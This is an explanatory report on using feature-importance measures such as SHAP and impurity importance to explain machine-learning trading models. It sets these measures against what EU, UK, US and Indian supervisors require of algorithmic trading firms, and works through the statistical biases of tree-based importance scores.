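# Explaining black-box trading models with feature-importance measures, and what the explanations are worth to supervisors

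## Machine-learning trading models and the measures used to explain them

Feature-importance measures score how much each input to a statistical model matters to its output. Trading firms use them to explain machine-learning models that forecast price moves, often over seconds or less. Such models tend to be black boxes, meaning that a person can inspect the inputs and the forecast but cannot follow the calculation that connects them because it has too many terms. An importance report reduces that calculation to one number per input, usually sorted from highest to lowest. Developers read the ranking to find mistakes in a model, while compliance staff and financial supervisors read it to find out why an algorithm sent its orders.

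Machine learning here means that a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of past examples. A *feature* is a measurable input to the model, and the *trading signal* is the output that a trading algorithm acts on, usually a predicted price move.

### From the order book to an order

Most modern exchanges run a limit order book, an electronic list of the buy and sell orders still waiting for a counterparty at each price. The highest price that any buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price that any seller asks is the best ask, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price. Firms usually condense the stream of changes to the book into features. A common one is order-book imbalance:

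imbalance = (shares wanted at the best bid − shares offered at the best ask) / (shares wanted + shares offered)

If buyers want 900 shares at the best bid and sellers offer 300 at the best ask, the imbalance is 600/1,200, or 0.5. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value often precedes a small price rise. *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ratio with the sign reversed and averages it over a time window.

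Suppose a firm uses a model with five features to predict how a share's mid-price will move over the next second. Real models are far larger.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A | Order-book imbalance, averaged over the last 1 second |
| B | Order-book imbalance, averaged over the last 10 seconds |
| Price trend | The recent change in the mid-price |
| Volatility | How widely the price has swung recently |
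| Random numbers | The output of a random-number generator, unrelated to the market |

A and B have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion. The random column is a benchmark, because a sensible measure applied to a well-fitted model should rank it last or nearly last.

The firm trains the model on many past moments, each with its five feature values and the price move that followed. The trained model turns any new set of five values into a forecast, such as a rise of 0.8 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Ordinary code then sends a buy order if the forecast exceeds 0.5 basis points, a sell order if it is below −0.5, and no order otherwise.

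Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, describe a system of this kind that they built for cryptocurrency futures rather than shares. They computed features from second-by-second records of orders and trades in five cryptocurrencies from January 2022 to October 2025, then trained a model to forecast the mid-price move over the next three seconds. In one of their simulations, the strategy bought at the best ask or sold at the best bid whenever the forecast move was larger than a fixed threshold.

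The Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises conduct on Dutch markets, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023). An *implicitly* machine-learning-based algorithm uses a model's output at a well-defined step, and a programmer has fixed what happens next. An *explicitly* machine-learning-based algorithm has no such step, because the learned model is itself the trading policy. The main way to build one is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earned a higher reward become more likely. The AFM's example is a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices to buy and sell. Its model chooses at which of a hundred price levels to place a bid, and the programmer does not know beforehand which one it will choose.

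The wording of a supervisor's questions to a firm matters. The AFM found that a firm asked "do you use machine learning in your trading?" may answer no even though its algorithms use a price or volatility estimate from a machine-learning model.

The AFM treats an implicit algorithm as having the same decision logic as its hand-written predecessor, since both follow the instruction "if the price will rise, buy". It concedes in a footnote that one could argue the opposite, and that view is more useful for explanation. A regression on 1,000 features needs explaining, unlike a trader's rule of thumb that triggers the same buy instruction, such as expecting a further rise once the price has gained 1% in ten seconds.

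For an implicit algorithm, importance scores explain only the forecast, although the threshold and the order size also determine what reaches the market. If the firm in the example raised its threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 basis points, a forecast of 0.8 basis points would no longer produce an order, but every importance score would stay the same. An examiner can find that change by reading the code. An explicit algorithm does not separate the forecast from the trading decision, so its importance scores would have to explain a choice among actions.

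### What Dutch trading firms use

In 2022, the AFM investigated the kinds of models that trading firms use. It read the literature, drafted a survey with input from several firms, and discussed the completed surveys in interviews with the firms' specialists. The study covered a small sample of four major proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money), according to the AFM's summary, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*.

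At these firms, 80 to 100% of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Options desks used machine learning more to calibrate quantities such as volatility than to set prices. Nearly all the models used supervised learning, in which each training example includes the right answer, here the price that followed. The models ranged from linear and logistic regression to neural networks, but the AFM does not give the share of each type.

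Firms built hundreds and sometimes thousands of features from a few quantities: the quantity of orders in the book, the price trend, volatility and order-book imbalance. They computed the same quantity over many windows (for example, imbalance over the last 1, 10 and 20 microseconds) and multiplied quantities together, such as trend by imbalance. The AFM points out that a developer can add a feature because it improves the forecast, without understanding why it does. Firms also updated the weights regularly, so an algorithm could respond differently to the same order book after an update.

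None of the four firms used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it might become promising. Their algorithms could send, amend or cancel orders only in ways that programmers had specified. Most firms worried little about explainability because they thought a supervisor should judge an algorithm by its orders.

These findings describe four firms in one year. The firms mostly make markets or exploit price differences between related instruments, over extremely short horizons. The AFM states that they do not represent high-frequency trading in general. The study also left out execution algorithms, the programs that brokers and pension funds use to carry out a large order after the investment decision has been made.

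The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports a later survey, broader but less detailed, from the first half of 2025. Of the 323 institutions that responded, 170 (53%) used AI or planned to within 12 months. Among proprietary traders, 26 of 36 (72%) did. Of those 26, 62% used AI to predict prices and 65% to tune the parameters of trading algorithms. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 80 to 100%, which is a share of algorithms rather than firms. The survey also counts tools for searching and summarising text as AI.

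Thirteen respondents across all licence types reported using reinforcement learning. The AFM does not report what they used it for, so the number is poor evidence that learned policies are sending orders. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM judged that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that most AI in trading remained embedded within models. Importance measures for forecasts therefore still suit most of the AI use the AFM has described.

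### How the models reach a forecast

In a linear regression, each feature has one weight, and the forecast is the weighted sum of the features. Other models have no single number that plays this role for each feature.

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. For the example share, it might start with "is A above 0.3?" and, if so, ask "is volatility below its usual level?" Each path ends in a group of past moments with the same answers, and the forecast for a new moment is the average price move in its group. To grow the tree, a program tries features and cut-off values and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between each past move and its group's average. It then repeats the search within each resulting group until the tree reaches a set depth or the groups become too small.

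Single trees are unstable, because training on a slightly different set of past moments can produce different questions. A *random forest* reduces this instability by averaging many trees. The program grows each tree on its own random sample of the training data and chooses each split from only a few randomly selected features, which makes the trees less alike. The forests of Aït-Sahalia and colleagues had 100 trees, each between three and seven questions deep.

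*Gradient boosting* also combines trees but grows them in sequence. Suppose the price rose by 1.0 basis point at some past moment and the first tree forecast 0.4. The remaining error is 0.6, and the program fits the second tree to the remaining errors at all past moments. It fits the third tree to the errors that remain after the second, and so on. The program usually scales down each correction so that no single tree dominates. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk used CatBoost, a widely available version of this method. Random forests and boosted trees are both called *tree ensembles*.

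A *neural network* consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs become the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the forecast. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the error. The nonlinear function lets the effect of imbalance on the forecast depend on volatility, trend and all the other inputs at once. Without it, the network would be equivalent to a single linear regression. *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) applied neural networks to order-book data and found that, for most of the stocks it covered, returns were predictable up to 50 book updates ahead.

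### Global and local importance

*Global importance* is a feature's role over a whole data set, such as all of last month's forecasts, while *local importance* is its role in a single forecast. The two can differ widely. For the example share, volatility may rank near the bottom over a quiet month but account for most of one forecast on the day of a profit warning.

Some measures calculate a feature's global score from its local scores. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk used SHAP to split each forecast into contributions from the individual features, then averaged the absolute size of each feature's contributions. Without absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel. A feature that adds 0.5 basis points to half the forecasts and subtracts 0.5 from the other half has a large influence but an average contribution of zero. Imbalance, bid-ask spread, and the distance of recent trade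 prices from the mid-price ranked highest for the cryptocurrencies they studied.

The simulation also contains an episode that calls for a local explanation. During the crash in cryptocurrency prices on 10 October 2025, at about 23:27, someone placed a large buy order near the top of the order book. The forecast briefly jumped, and the strategy acted on it immediately, while prices were collapsing. A ranking over nearly four years of data shows that imbalance matters to this model in general, but an investigator would need each feature's contribution to the forecast at 23:27 to attribute that trade to that order.

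A feature's importance can be defined in several ways, each of which leads to a different score. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) adds up how much the splits on a feature reduced the error of a tree ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) tests a learned policy by leaving out whole groups of features and comparing the trading results, which were worst without the order-book volumes. Other measures shuffle a feature's values or track how a neural network's output responds as an input changes. All of these measures describe the model rather than the market, and *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* warns that its own charts show "predictive contribution within each fitted model, not statistical significance or causality".

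### Why market data are difficult for importance measures

Most of a share price's movement over the next few seconds is unpredictable. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues studied 101 large US stocks in 2019 and 2020, and explained about 10% of the variation in five-second returns for the median stock, using data the model had not seen in training. They predicted the direction correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These are strong results for finance. The proportion of variation explained fell to about 4% at 30 seconds, and predictability disappeared within about five minutes. They describe predictability over the days and months that matter to most investors as small and hard to establish.

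So how weak the signal is depends on the horizon, but even at five seconds about 90% of the variation is unexplained. That remainder contains many chance patterns, and a flexible model will fit some of them. The random column in the example may then score above zero either because the measure is faulty or because it correctly shows that the model depends on noise, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

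Near-duplicate features cause a different problem. If features A and B have a correlation of 0.95, a straight-line fit on A accounts for about 90% of the variation in B (0.95 squared). One model can rely on A, another on B, and a third on both equally, producing almost the same forecasts but three different importance rankings. Real feature sets are likely to contain such near-duplicates. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues computed 13 quantities over 9 time windows to get 117 features, and the AFM's firms used many more.

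Xu (2019), in *Multi-Level Order-Flow Imbalance in a Limit Order Book*, measured the net flow of buy and sell orders at successive price levels and found strong correlations between levels in all six stocks of the sample. Which levels appeared to matter depended on the fitting method, although the model was linear and its weights could be read directly. Under ridge regression, which suits correlated inputs, even levels deep in the book were strongly significant, "a very different conclusion" from that of the earlier fit.

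The relationships these models learn also change over time. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues refitted their model for every trading day on the previous five days of data, and readjusted its settings every 20 trading days. A feature-importance report on one day's model therefore does not strictly apply to the next day's. The problem is greater for algorithms that keep learning while they trade. The AFM notes that their behaviour may drift with new data or market conditions even if nobody changes the code.

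By contrast, Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk found that the importance rankings of their features were highly correlated across five cryptocurrencies of very different size, and that mostly the same features ranked highest when they changed the training objective or slightly moved the forecast horizon. But before training they had left out the deeper levels of the order book and redundant aggregates, partly to keep the feature set interpretable. Their result makes it plausible that broad families of features keep their rank, though it gives a firm much less assurance about the rankings in a model with dozens of versions of imbalance.

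## What supervisors ask firms to explain

Whether an unstable ranking matters depends on what its reader needs to find out. Some reshuffling among near-duplicate features is acceptable to a developer looking for a faulty data feed, but not to a compliance officer who has told a supervisor that the model relies on one of those features rather than another. Trading firms therefore need to know what supervisors require of them before they choose a method. In the EU, most of those requirements come from a regulation that does not mention machine learning.

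The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out how investment firms must organise, test and monitor algorithmic trading. It is a regulatory technical standard (RTS), which adds detailed rules to a broader law, in this case MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment services and trading venues.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, interprets these rules broadly. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) classifies trading as algorithmic even if a trader must approve every order, because a program has still chosen the price, quantity or timing. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not covered, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. The forecasting model in the five-feature example sends no orders, but ESMA's list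 of covered activities includes machine-learning strategies that only influence an order's parameters, so the firm could not treat the model as research separate from its trading system.

### Understanding and challenge

Under Article 2 of RTS 6, compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work, and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the algorithms in technical detail. Under Article 3, risk and compliance staff must know enough about algorithmic trading to follow up automatic alerts, and must have the authority to challenge the people who run an algorithm when its trading looks disorderly or abusive.

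Neither article defines "a general understanding". In an annex to its 2023 study, the AFM argued that the phrase covers the basics of machine learning, including the consequences of choosing a neural network over a linear regression. On that reading, a compliance officer should be able to ask a developer why a model uses forty versions of order-book imbalance and judge whether the answer makes sense, but need not be able to reproduce a forecast.

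Evidence on how firms meet this standard comes mainly from Britain, which kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. *MiFID RTS 6*, a glossary entry in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes that version as part of UK law. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined the self-assessments and validation reports of ten proprietary trading firms. At some firms, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and questioned developers before deployment about how an algorithm would behave. At others, they knew too little to challenge developers much, and some had a weak grasp of the controls that block faulty orders. The review mostly refers to "some firms" or "many firms" without giving numbers, so it establishes that this gap in knowledge exists but not how common it is. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls*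 (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, adds that the FCA used attestations, which are formal commitments to fix problems, with two firms.

### Behaviour before and after deployment

Article 5 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have development and testing methods in place before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. These methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working effectively in stressed markets. Article 7 requires the firm to run these tests in an environment separate from live trading.

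The AFM's annex lists Articles 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13 as examples of provisions that a lack of explainability may affect, and it devotes the most space to testing. A model may have so many features, related in such complicated ways, that nobody can tell from reading it how the algorithm will trade in given circumstances. The algorithm's output may then be the only evidence of whether it trades as intended. The firm therefore has to run the algorithm through every relevant set of circumstances beforehand, and decide in advance what would count as disorderly. The simulated market also has to reproduce the reactions of other firms' algorithms realistically, which is difficult.

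Trading firms tend to reply that their surveillance systems would catch unintended behaviour immediately. The AFM does not accept this as a substitute for making sure that an algorithm behaves properly in the first place, which Article 5 requires. The FCA similarly found that some of its ten firms considered the risk of misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than in testing. Some firms tested their algorithms against historical periods of market stress and updated these tests promptly after each new period, while others ran simulations that lacked sophistication or covered a narrow range of conditions.

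Article 10 of RTS 6 also requires stress testing, in which a firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This measures capacity, so a model could pass even if its forecasts become absurd when the gap between bid and ask widens tenfold.

Once an algorithm is live, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order (Article 12). Its automated surveillance system must monitor every order for signs of market manipulation and be able to replay and analyse the order data afterwards (Article 13). An investigator can therefore expect to learn which algorithm sent an order and what the firm's order and transaction data looked like at the time. These articles do not require the firm to record why the model produced a particular forecast.

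Some people think supervisors should not pursue that last point very far. In a 2020 paper that the AFM quotes, Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey suggested shifting attention from how a firm documents a model and how the model reaches its prediction to how the model behaves, for instance under adversarial stress tests. The Dutch firms that wanted supervisors to judge them by their orders held a similar view. There is a good case for this when the concern is harm to the market, because a manipulative pattern shows up in the orders whatever the model computed. But orders show only how an algorithm responded to situations that have already occurred, in the market or in a test. Assessing how it would respond to other situations requires at least a partial account of what the model computes.

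### What ESMA means by "explainable"

In its briefing of 26 February 2026, ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and points to two existing articles through which firms can show that they control it. One is Article 9, which requires a firm to assess and validate its algorithms and their governance every year. The risk management function writes the validation report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. ESMA wants national supervisors to look at how firms deal with AI in this annual validation, so a feature-importance report would most naturally reach a supervisor as part of the validation file.

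ESMA also draws on Article 2, which requires a firm to ensure that its compliance staff have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this duty that algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

That conclusion goes further than Article 2. The article concerns what people in the firm know, but ESMA derives from it a property that the algorithm should have. A firm could object that its compliance staff understand the forecasting model in general terms, including its training data, its target and the limits on its orders, even though nobody can explain a particular forecast. ESMA does not address this objection or specify who should find the explanation adequate. The briefing is also non-binding, and national authorities do not have to declare whether they follow it.

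ESMA's expectations have no legal force of their own, but Dutch firms may still have to show their supervisor how they meet them. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified*, published on 1 April 2026, the AFM called on firms to build ESMA's expectations into their risk management. The AFM expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable, with clear lines of accountability. It also announced that it would request validation reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

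The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for a model that forecasts prices. According to ESMA's reading, AI-based algorithmic trading currently falls outside the high-risk category. High-risk systems face strict obligations, such as a conformity assessment before they reach the market. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually, so this could change. The Act's transparency duties apply to systems intended to interact directly with people, so they do not cover an order-book model.

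### When a retrained model counts as a new one

In 2023 the AFM asked the industry when an updated trading algorithm, for instance one with a retrained model, becomes a new algorithm, but did not offer an answer. The distinction matters because firms report which algorithm executed each transaction, and supervisors use these reports to find algorithms that behave suspiciously. A new algorithm also needs testing.

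RTS 6 requires a firm to record when it made a material change to its trading software, who made it, who approved it and what it was. A designated person must review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, and the depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change. The firm must also have procedures for telling the responsible traders, compliance and risk management about any change in functionality. The regulation does not define "material".

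ESMA's briefing fills the gap by broadly defining a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA describes it as good practice to consider retesting after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change in the output.

Read literally, this would require a firm using the forecasting model of Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, which is refitted for every trading day, to review, approve and record about 250 changes a year. "Consider" leaves a firm room to treat an ordinary refit as routine, but the firm then needs to measure how far the new model departs from the old one. It also needs a fixed earlier version for comparison, because comparing only with yesterday's model would miss the slow accumulation of changes that ESMA describes.

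The FCA found that most of the ten British firms had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, and some checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. The FCA doesn't mention machine learning in this review, so it is unclear whether these practices extend to refitted weights.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, meaning the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve introduced it in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter numbered SR 26-2 that replaces SR 11-7, the standard reference since 2011. The guidance addresses banking organisations, so it does not cover stand-alone proprietary trading firms.

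The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to that letter, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The boosted trees or neural network behind a trading signal clearly meet this definition. Fixed rules with no such theory behind them do not, and that may well exclude the line of code that buys whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 basis points. RTS 6 does cover that line, because its duties apply to the algorithm that determines the order. A bank that trades on both sides of the Atlantic could therefore have to explain only the forecast to US supervisors, but both the forecast and the trading rule to European ones.

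Much of the guidance has a counterpart in RTS 6. The American agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. Validation assesses the model's conceptual soundness (whether its design and assumptions hold up) and compares its outputs with what happened later. For models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, the guidance mentions "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models as assessments that may be more practical. Feature importance would qualify as an interpretability measure, though the guidance does not name it.

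The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for non-compliance alone, although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, but it does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether a reinforcement-learning policy that chose its own orders would be covered. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

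British banks answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) as well as the FCA. The PRA has its own supervisory statements on algorithmic trading (SS5/18) and model risk (SS1/23). In *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls*, Grant Thornton thinks the FCA is in effect holding proprietary traders to standards comparable to those for banks. The FCA itself describes its review as a check against RTS 6.

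### India's black-box category

India is unusual in using the term "black box" in its trading rules, but the rules use it in a different sense from this report. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), covers algorithms that vendors offer to retail investors through brokers. Under the circular, an algorithm is a white box if its logic is disclosed and replicable, and a black box if the user does not know the logic and cannot replicate it.

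In India, whether an algorithm counts as a black box depends on what the customer can see. A vendor's secret ten-line rule is a black box even though the vendor could easily explain it in full. A neural network with published weights is harder to classify. Anyone could replicate its forecasts, but SEBI also expects users to be able to understand a white box's logic, and publishing a few million weights does not make the logic understandable.

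SEBI's circular requires the provider of a black-box algorithm to register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each such algorithm and confirm to the exchanges that the report exists. Under the same clause, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), a research analyst who wants to offer a black box must first become an approved algorithm provider. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report. This is formally stricter than ESMA's advice to consider retesting, but SEBI does not say whether retraining changes the "logic", and it leaves the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs approval again. The circular also does not specify what the research report must contain.

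After brokers asked for more time, SEBI (2025) set 1 April 2026 as the date the framework applies to all of them. Separate rules on AI are still to come. SEBI's *Guidelines for responsible usage of AI/ML in Indian securities markets* (2025), a consultation paper from that June, lists lack of explainability among the risks. IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reported on 15 November that the chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, had promised detailed guidelines soon, with mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions. SEBI was still preparing them on 21 November, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

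### Six questions for an explanation

RTS 6, ESMA's briefing, the AFM's expectations, the FCA's review, SR 26-2 and SEBI's circular on retail algorithms do not prescribe a feature-importance method. SR 26-2, the American guidance, comes closest because it mentions interpretability measures, but only as one option, and the guidance is not binding. Including SHAP in a validation report is therefore neither required nor sufficient to meet these rules. The firm has to choose a method and show that it provides the information the supervisor wants.

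The duties described above come down to six questions. They are a working list rather than the wording of any one rule.

1. *What drives the signal?* This asks which features account for the model's forecasts in general, and whether they match the firm's own description of its strategy. Article 2 and ESMA's call for explainable algorithms both lead here. If the firm in the example tells its compliance staff that it trades on order-book imbalance, they would want to know if most of the forecast in fact came from volatility, or from the random numbers.

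2. *What changed since the last version?* The answer has to compare two models. It also has to separate a real change in what the model has learned from the reshuffling among near-duplicates that retraining can produce by itself. If A and B swap places overnight, a reviewer under Article 11 needs to know whether the algorithm will trade any differently.

3. *Does the model lean on inputs that others can manipulate?* The AFM named being manipulated as one of the two main risks of the algorithms it studied. A common technique is spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading in order to mislead others. With 900 shares wanted and 300 offered, as in the earlier example, a spoofer who adds a buy order for 1,800 shares lifts the imbalance from 0.5 to 0.8, and can cancel the order once the model has reacted. Surveillance under Article 13 looks for manipulation in the firm's own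 trading, so it may not notice when the firm is the victim.

4. *Does it use information it should not?* Some information is off limits by law, such as inside information about a company. Other information is off limits because the model will not have it when it trades. A volatility feature that accidentally included the second being forecast would make the model look superb in testing and fail in the market. The first problem is a matter for the Market Abuse Regulation, which RTS 6 tells firms to monitor their systems against, and the second undermines every test result the firm submits under Article 5.

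5. *How will it behave in unusual markets?* Here the subject is the whole algorithm, including its order code and risk limits. The relevant conditions are also, almost by definition, rare in the data from which a firm would calculate a global ranking.

6. *Why did it send this order?* Article 12 gives an investigator the name of the algorithm, and the replay under Article 13 gives the surrounding order data. What remains is to connect the inputs to the forecast and the forecast to the order. For the cryptocurrency strategy's purchase during the October 2025 crash, that takes the trading threshold as well as the feature contributions. A firm that refits its model every day must also have kept the version that was running at that moment.

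## Importance scores computed from the splits of tree ensembles

The measure of what drives a tree ensemble's signal that takes the least computation is *impurity importance*, also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI). A feature's impurity importance is the total improvement in fit from the splits that use it. Training already calculates the improvement from each split, so adding them up takes almost no extra computation.

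### From one split to a score

Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. Suppose for the moment that the firm's tree predicts only whether the price will rise or fall. The usual measure is then Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. For eight past moments, four followed by a rise and four by a fall, it is

1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

The tree asks whether A, the one-second imbalance, is above 0.3, which divides the eight moments into two groups of four. One group has three rises and one fall, and the other has one rise and three falls. Each has an impurity of

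1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375

The average over the two groups, weighted by their size, is also 0.375, so impurity has fallen by 0.125. The program credits that amount to A.

The program then multiplies the credit by the share of the training data that reached this point in the tree. If the eight moments are the whole training set, A keeps the full 0.125, but if they are eight out of 80, it gets 0.0125. A's score for the tree is the sum over all splits on A:

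importance = Σ (observations at the split / all observations) × (fall in impurity)

The forest's score is the average over its trees. Many libraries finally rescale the scores so that they sum to 1.

The firm's real model forecasts the size of the move, so its impurity is the variance of the price moves in a group. Every other step is the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that Gini impurity is also a variance when each outcome has its own 0-or-1 column, so findings about one version generally apply to the other.

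### Gain, split count and cover

Boosting libraries offer several scores under similar names. *Gain* is the counterpart of impurity importance. In the LightGBM library, according to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), it is the total reduction in the model's loss (the error that training minimises) from all splits on a feature. The XGBoost library uses "gain" for the average reduction per split and has a separate option for the total. *Split count*, which some libraries call weight or frequency, is the number of splits that use the feature. *Cover* reflects how many observations those splits affect.

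These scores can disagree completely, as some invented numbers for the example model show:

| Feature | Split count | Total gain | Average gain | Average cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 6 | 900 |
| Price trend | 2 | 20 | 10 | 400 |
| Volatility | 40 | 40 | 1 | 200 |

Volatility ranks first by split count, A by total gain, and price trend by average gain. A chart labelled "feature importance" is therefore hard to interpret unless the firm states which score it shows.

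Split count is the crudest of these scores because it counts a split that barely improves the forecast as much as one that improves it greatly. Many splits in a forest barely improve it. In *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026) simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, at most ten of them informative. Only 8.4% of the splits in their random forests used an informative feature, because each split could choose from only a few randomly selected features.

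### When the score has a clear meaning

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) proved in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that a feature's impurity importance in a single tree, divided by the variance of the outcome, equals the share of variation explained by a forecast that uses only the tree's splits on that feature. This share is calculated on the training data, so it includes whatever the tree fitted by chance.

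Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, showed that if the features are independent and their effects add up, the score from a tree of limited depth approaches the variance that each feature contributes to the outcome. Order-book features meet neither condition. When effects multiply, as when imbalance matters more in a strong trend, the same feature can receive different scores from two equally valid trees.

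When features are correlated, the theory determines only their combined score. In Scornet's example, two features contribute equally to the outcome. At a correlation of 0.94, about the same as between A and B, one ideal tree can give the first feature 98% of the pair's credit under the formulas, and another can give it 2%. A random forest evens this out by averaging many different trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that a single boosted model tends to concentrate the credit on whichever feature it split on early. A firm can therefore defend a statement about the imbalance features as a group more easily than one about A and B separately.

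### Features with many possible cuts

Feature A took eight different values in the example split, so the program had seven possible cuts and kept the best one. A yes/no feature, such as whether the last trade was a purchase, allows only one cut.

Suppose neither feature is related to the price, and the four rises and four falls occur in random order. There are 70 possible orders. The best of the seven cuts gets a credit of at least 0.125 in 54 of them (77%), while a yes/no feature that divides the moments evenly does so in 34 (49%). A feature with 10,000 distinct values in a node has 9,999 possible cuts, while a yes/no feature still has only one.

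Statisticians already knew that single trees prefer features with many possible cuts. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues showed that random forests' importance scores inherit this preference. They simulated 120 observations with a random yes/no outcome and five unrelated features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The average scores over 1,000 runs should have been equal, but impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. In a second simulation, only the two-category feature affected the outcome, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify it as the informative feature. Split count was also biased, though less strongly.

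Trading data can mix feature types in the same way. Imbalance is close to continuous, but the bid-ask spread may be one or two minimum price steps for most of the day, and a flag for a scheduled news release has two values. An impurity ranking will tend to understate the importance of the spread and the flag. The bias matters much less for a model whose inputs are all moving averages.

### Credit for fitting noise

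Even if every column had the same number of possible cuts, the random-number column would still score above zero. The program chooses each split because it improves the fit to the training data, then scores the split on the same data. No split can score below zero, so the column's total score rises whenever the program splits on it.

Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, derived how importance is divided between the features when a model has one continuous and one yes/no feature. In fully grown trees, which keep splitting until every group contains a single outcome, the yes/no feature gets credit only for the variation it really explains. Once a tree has split on it, the feature is constant in each branch and cannot be used again. All later splits use the continuous feature, so that feature gets credit for its own contribution plus all of the noise.

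This distortion is large when the signal is as weak as it is in markets. Suppose a continuous feature and a yes/no feature are equally informative, each explaining 5% of the variation in price moves, and the other 90% is noise, roughly the proportion Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found at five seconds. Li and Melikechi's formula then gives the continuous feature 95% of the importance and the yes/no feature 5%.

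Importance scores from trading models need not be this bad, because the models' trees are often shallow, like those of Aït-Sahalia and colleagues. Li and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected credit given to irrelevant features. The limit rises with the depth of the trees and falls in proportion to the minimum number of observations in a final group. In their simulation with 200 observations, the scores of irrelevant features dropped significantly when they raised that minimum from 1 to 50. Scornet advises against any use of impurity importance from fully grown trees. A validator should therefore ask for the tree depth and the minimum group size before reading the importance chart.

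Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 hides the problem. Another of Li and Melikechi's results implies that if a model has five interchangeable continuous features and none predicts anything, each has an expected score of 20%, so a chart of the scores would look like that of a well-diversified strategy.

Correlation makes impurity importance even less reliable when the signal is weak. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 250 observations of 100 features, 50 of them correlated with one another and 50 independent. Only six of the correlated features affected the outcome, and together they explained 10% of its variation. At high correlations, impurity importance ranked the independent features, which had no effect, above the six that did. Near-duplicates divide the same splits among themselves, so each gets few, while an independent feature shares its splits with no other. A trading firm has far more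 than 250 observations, which should weaken the effect if the trees' final groups are large. But a feature set with dozens of versions of imbalance has the same correlated structure.

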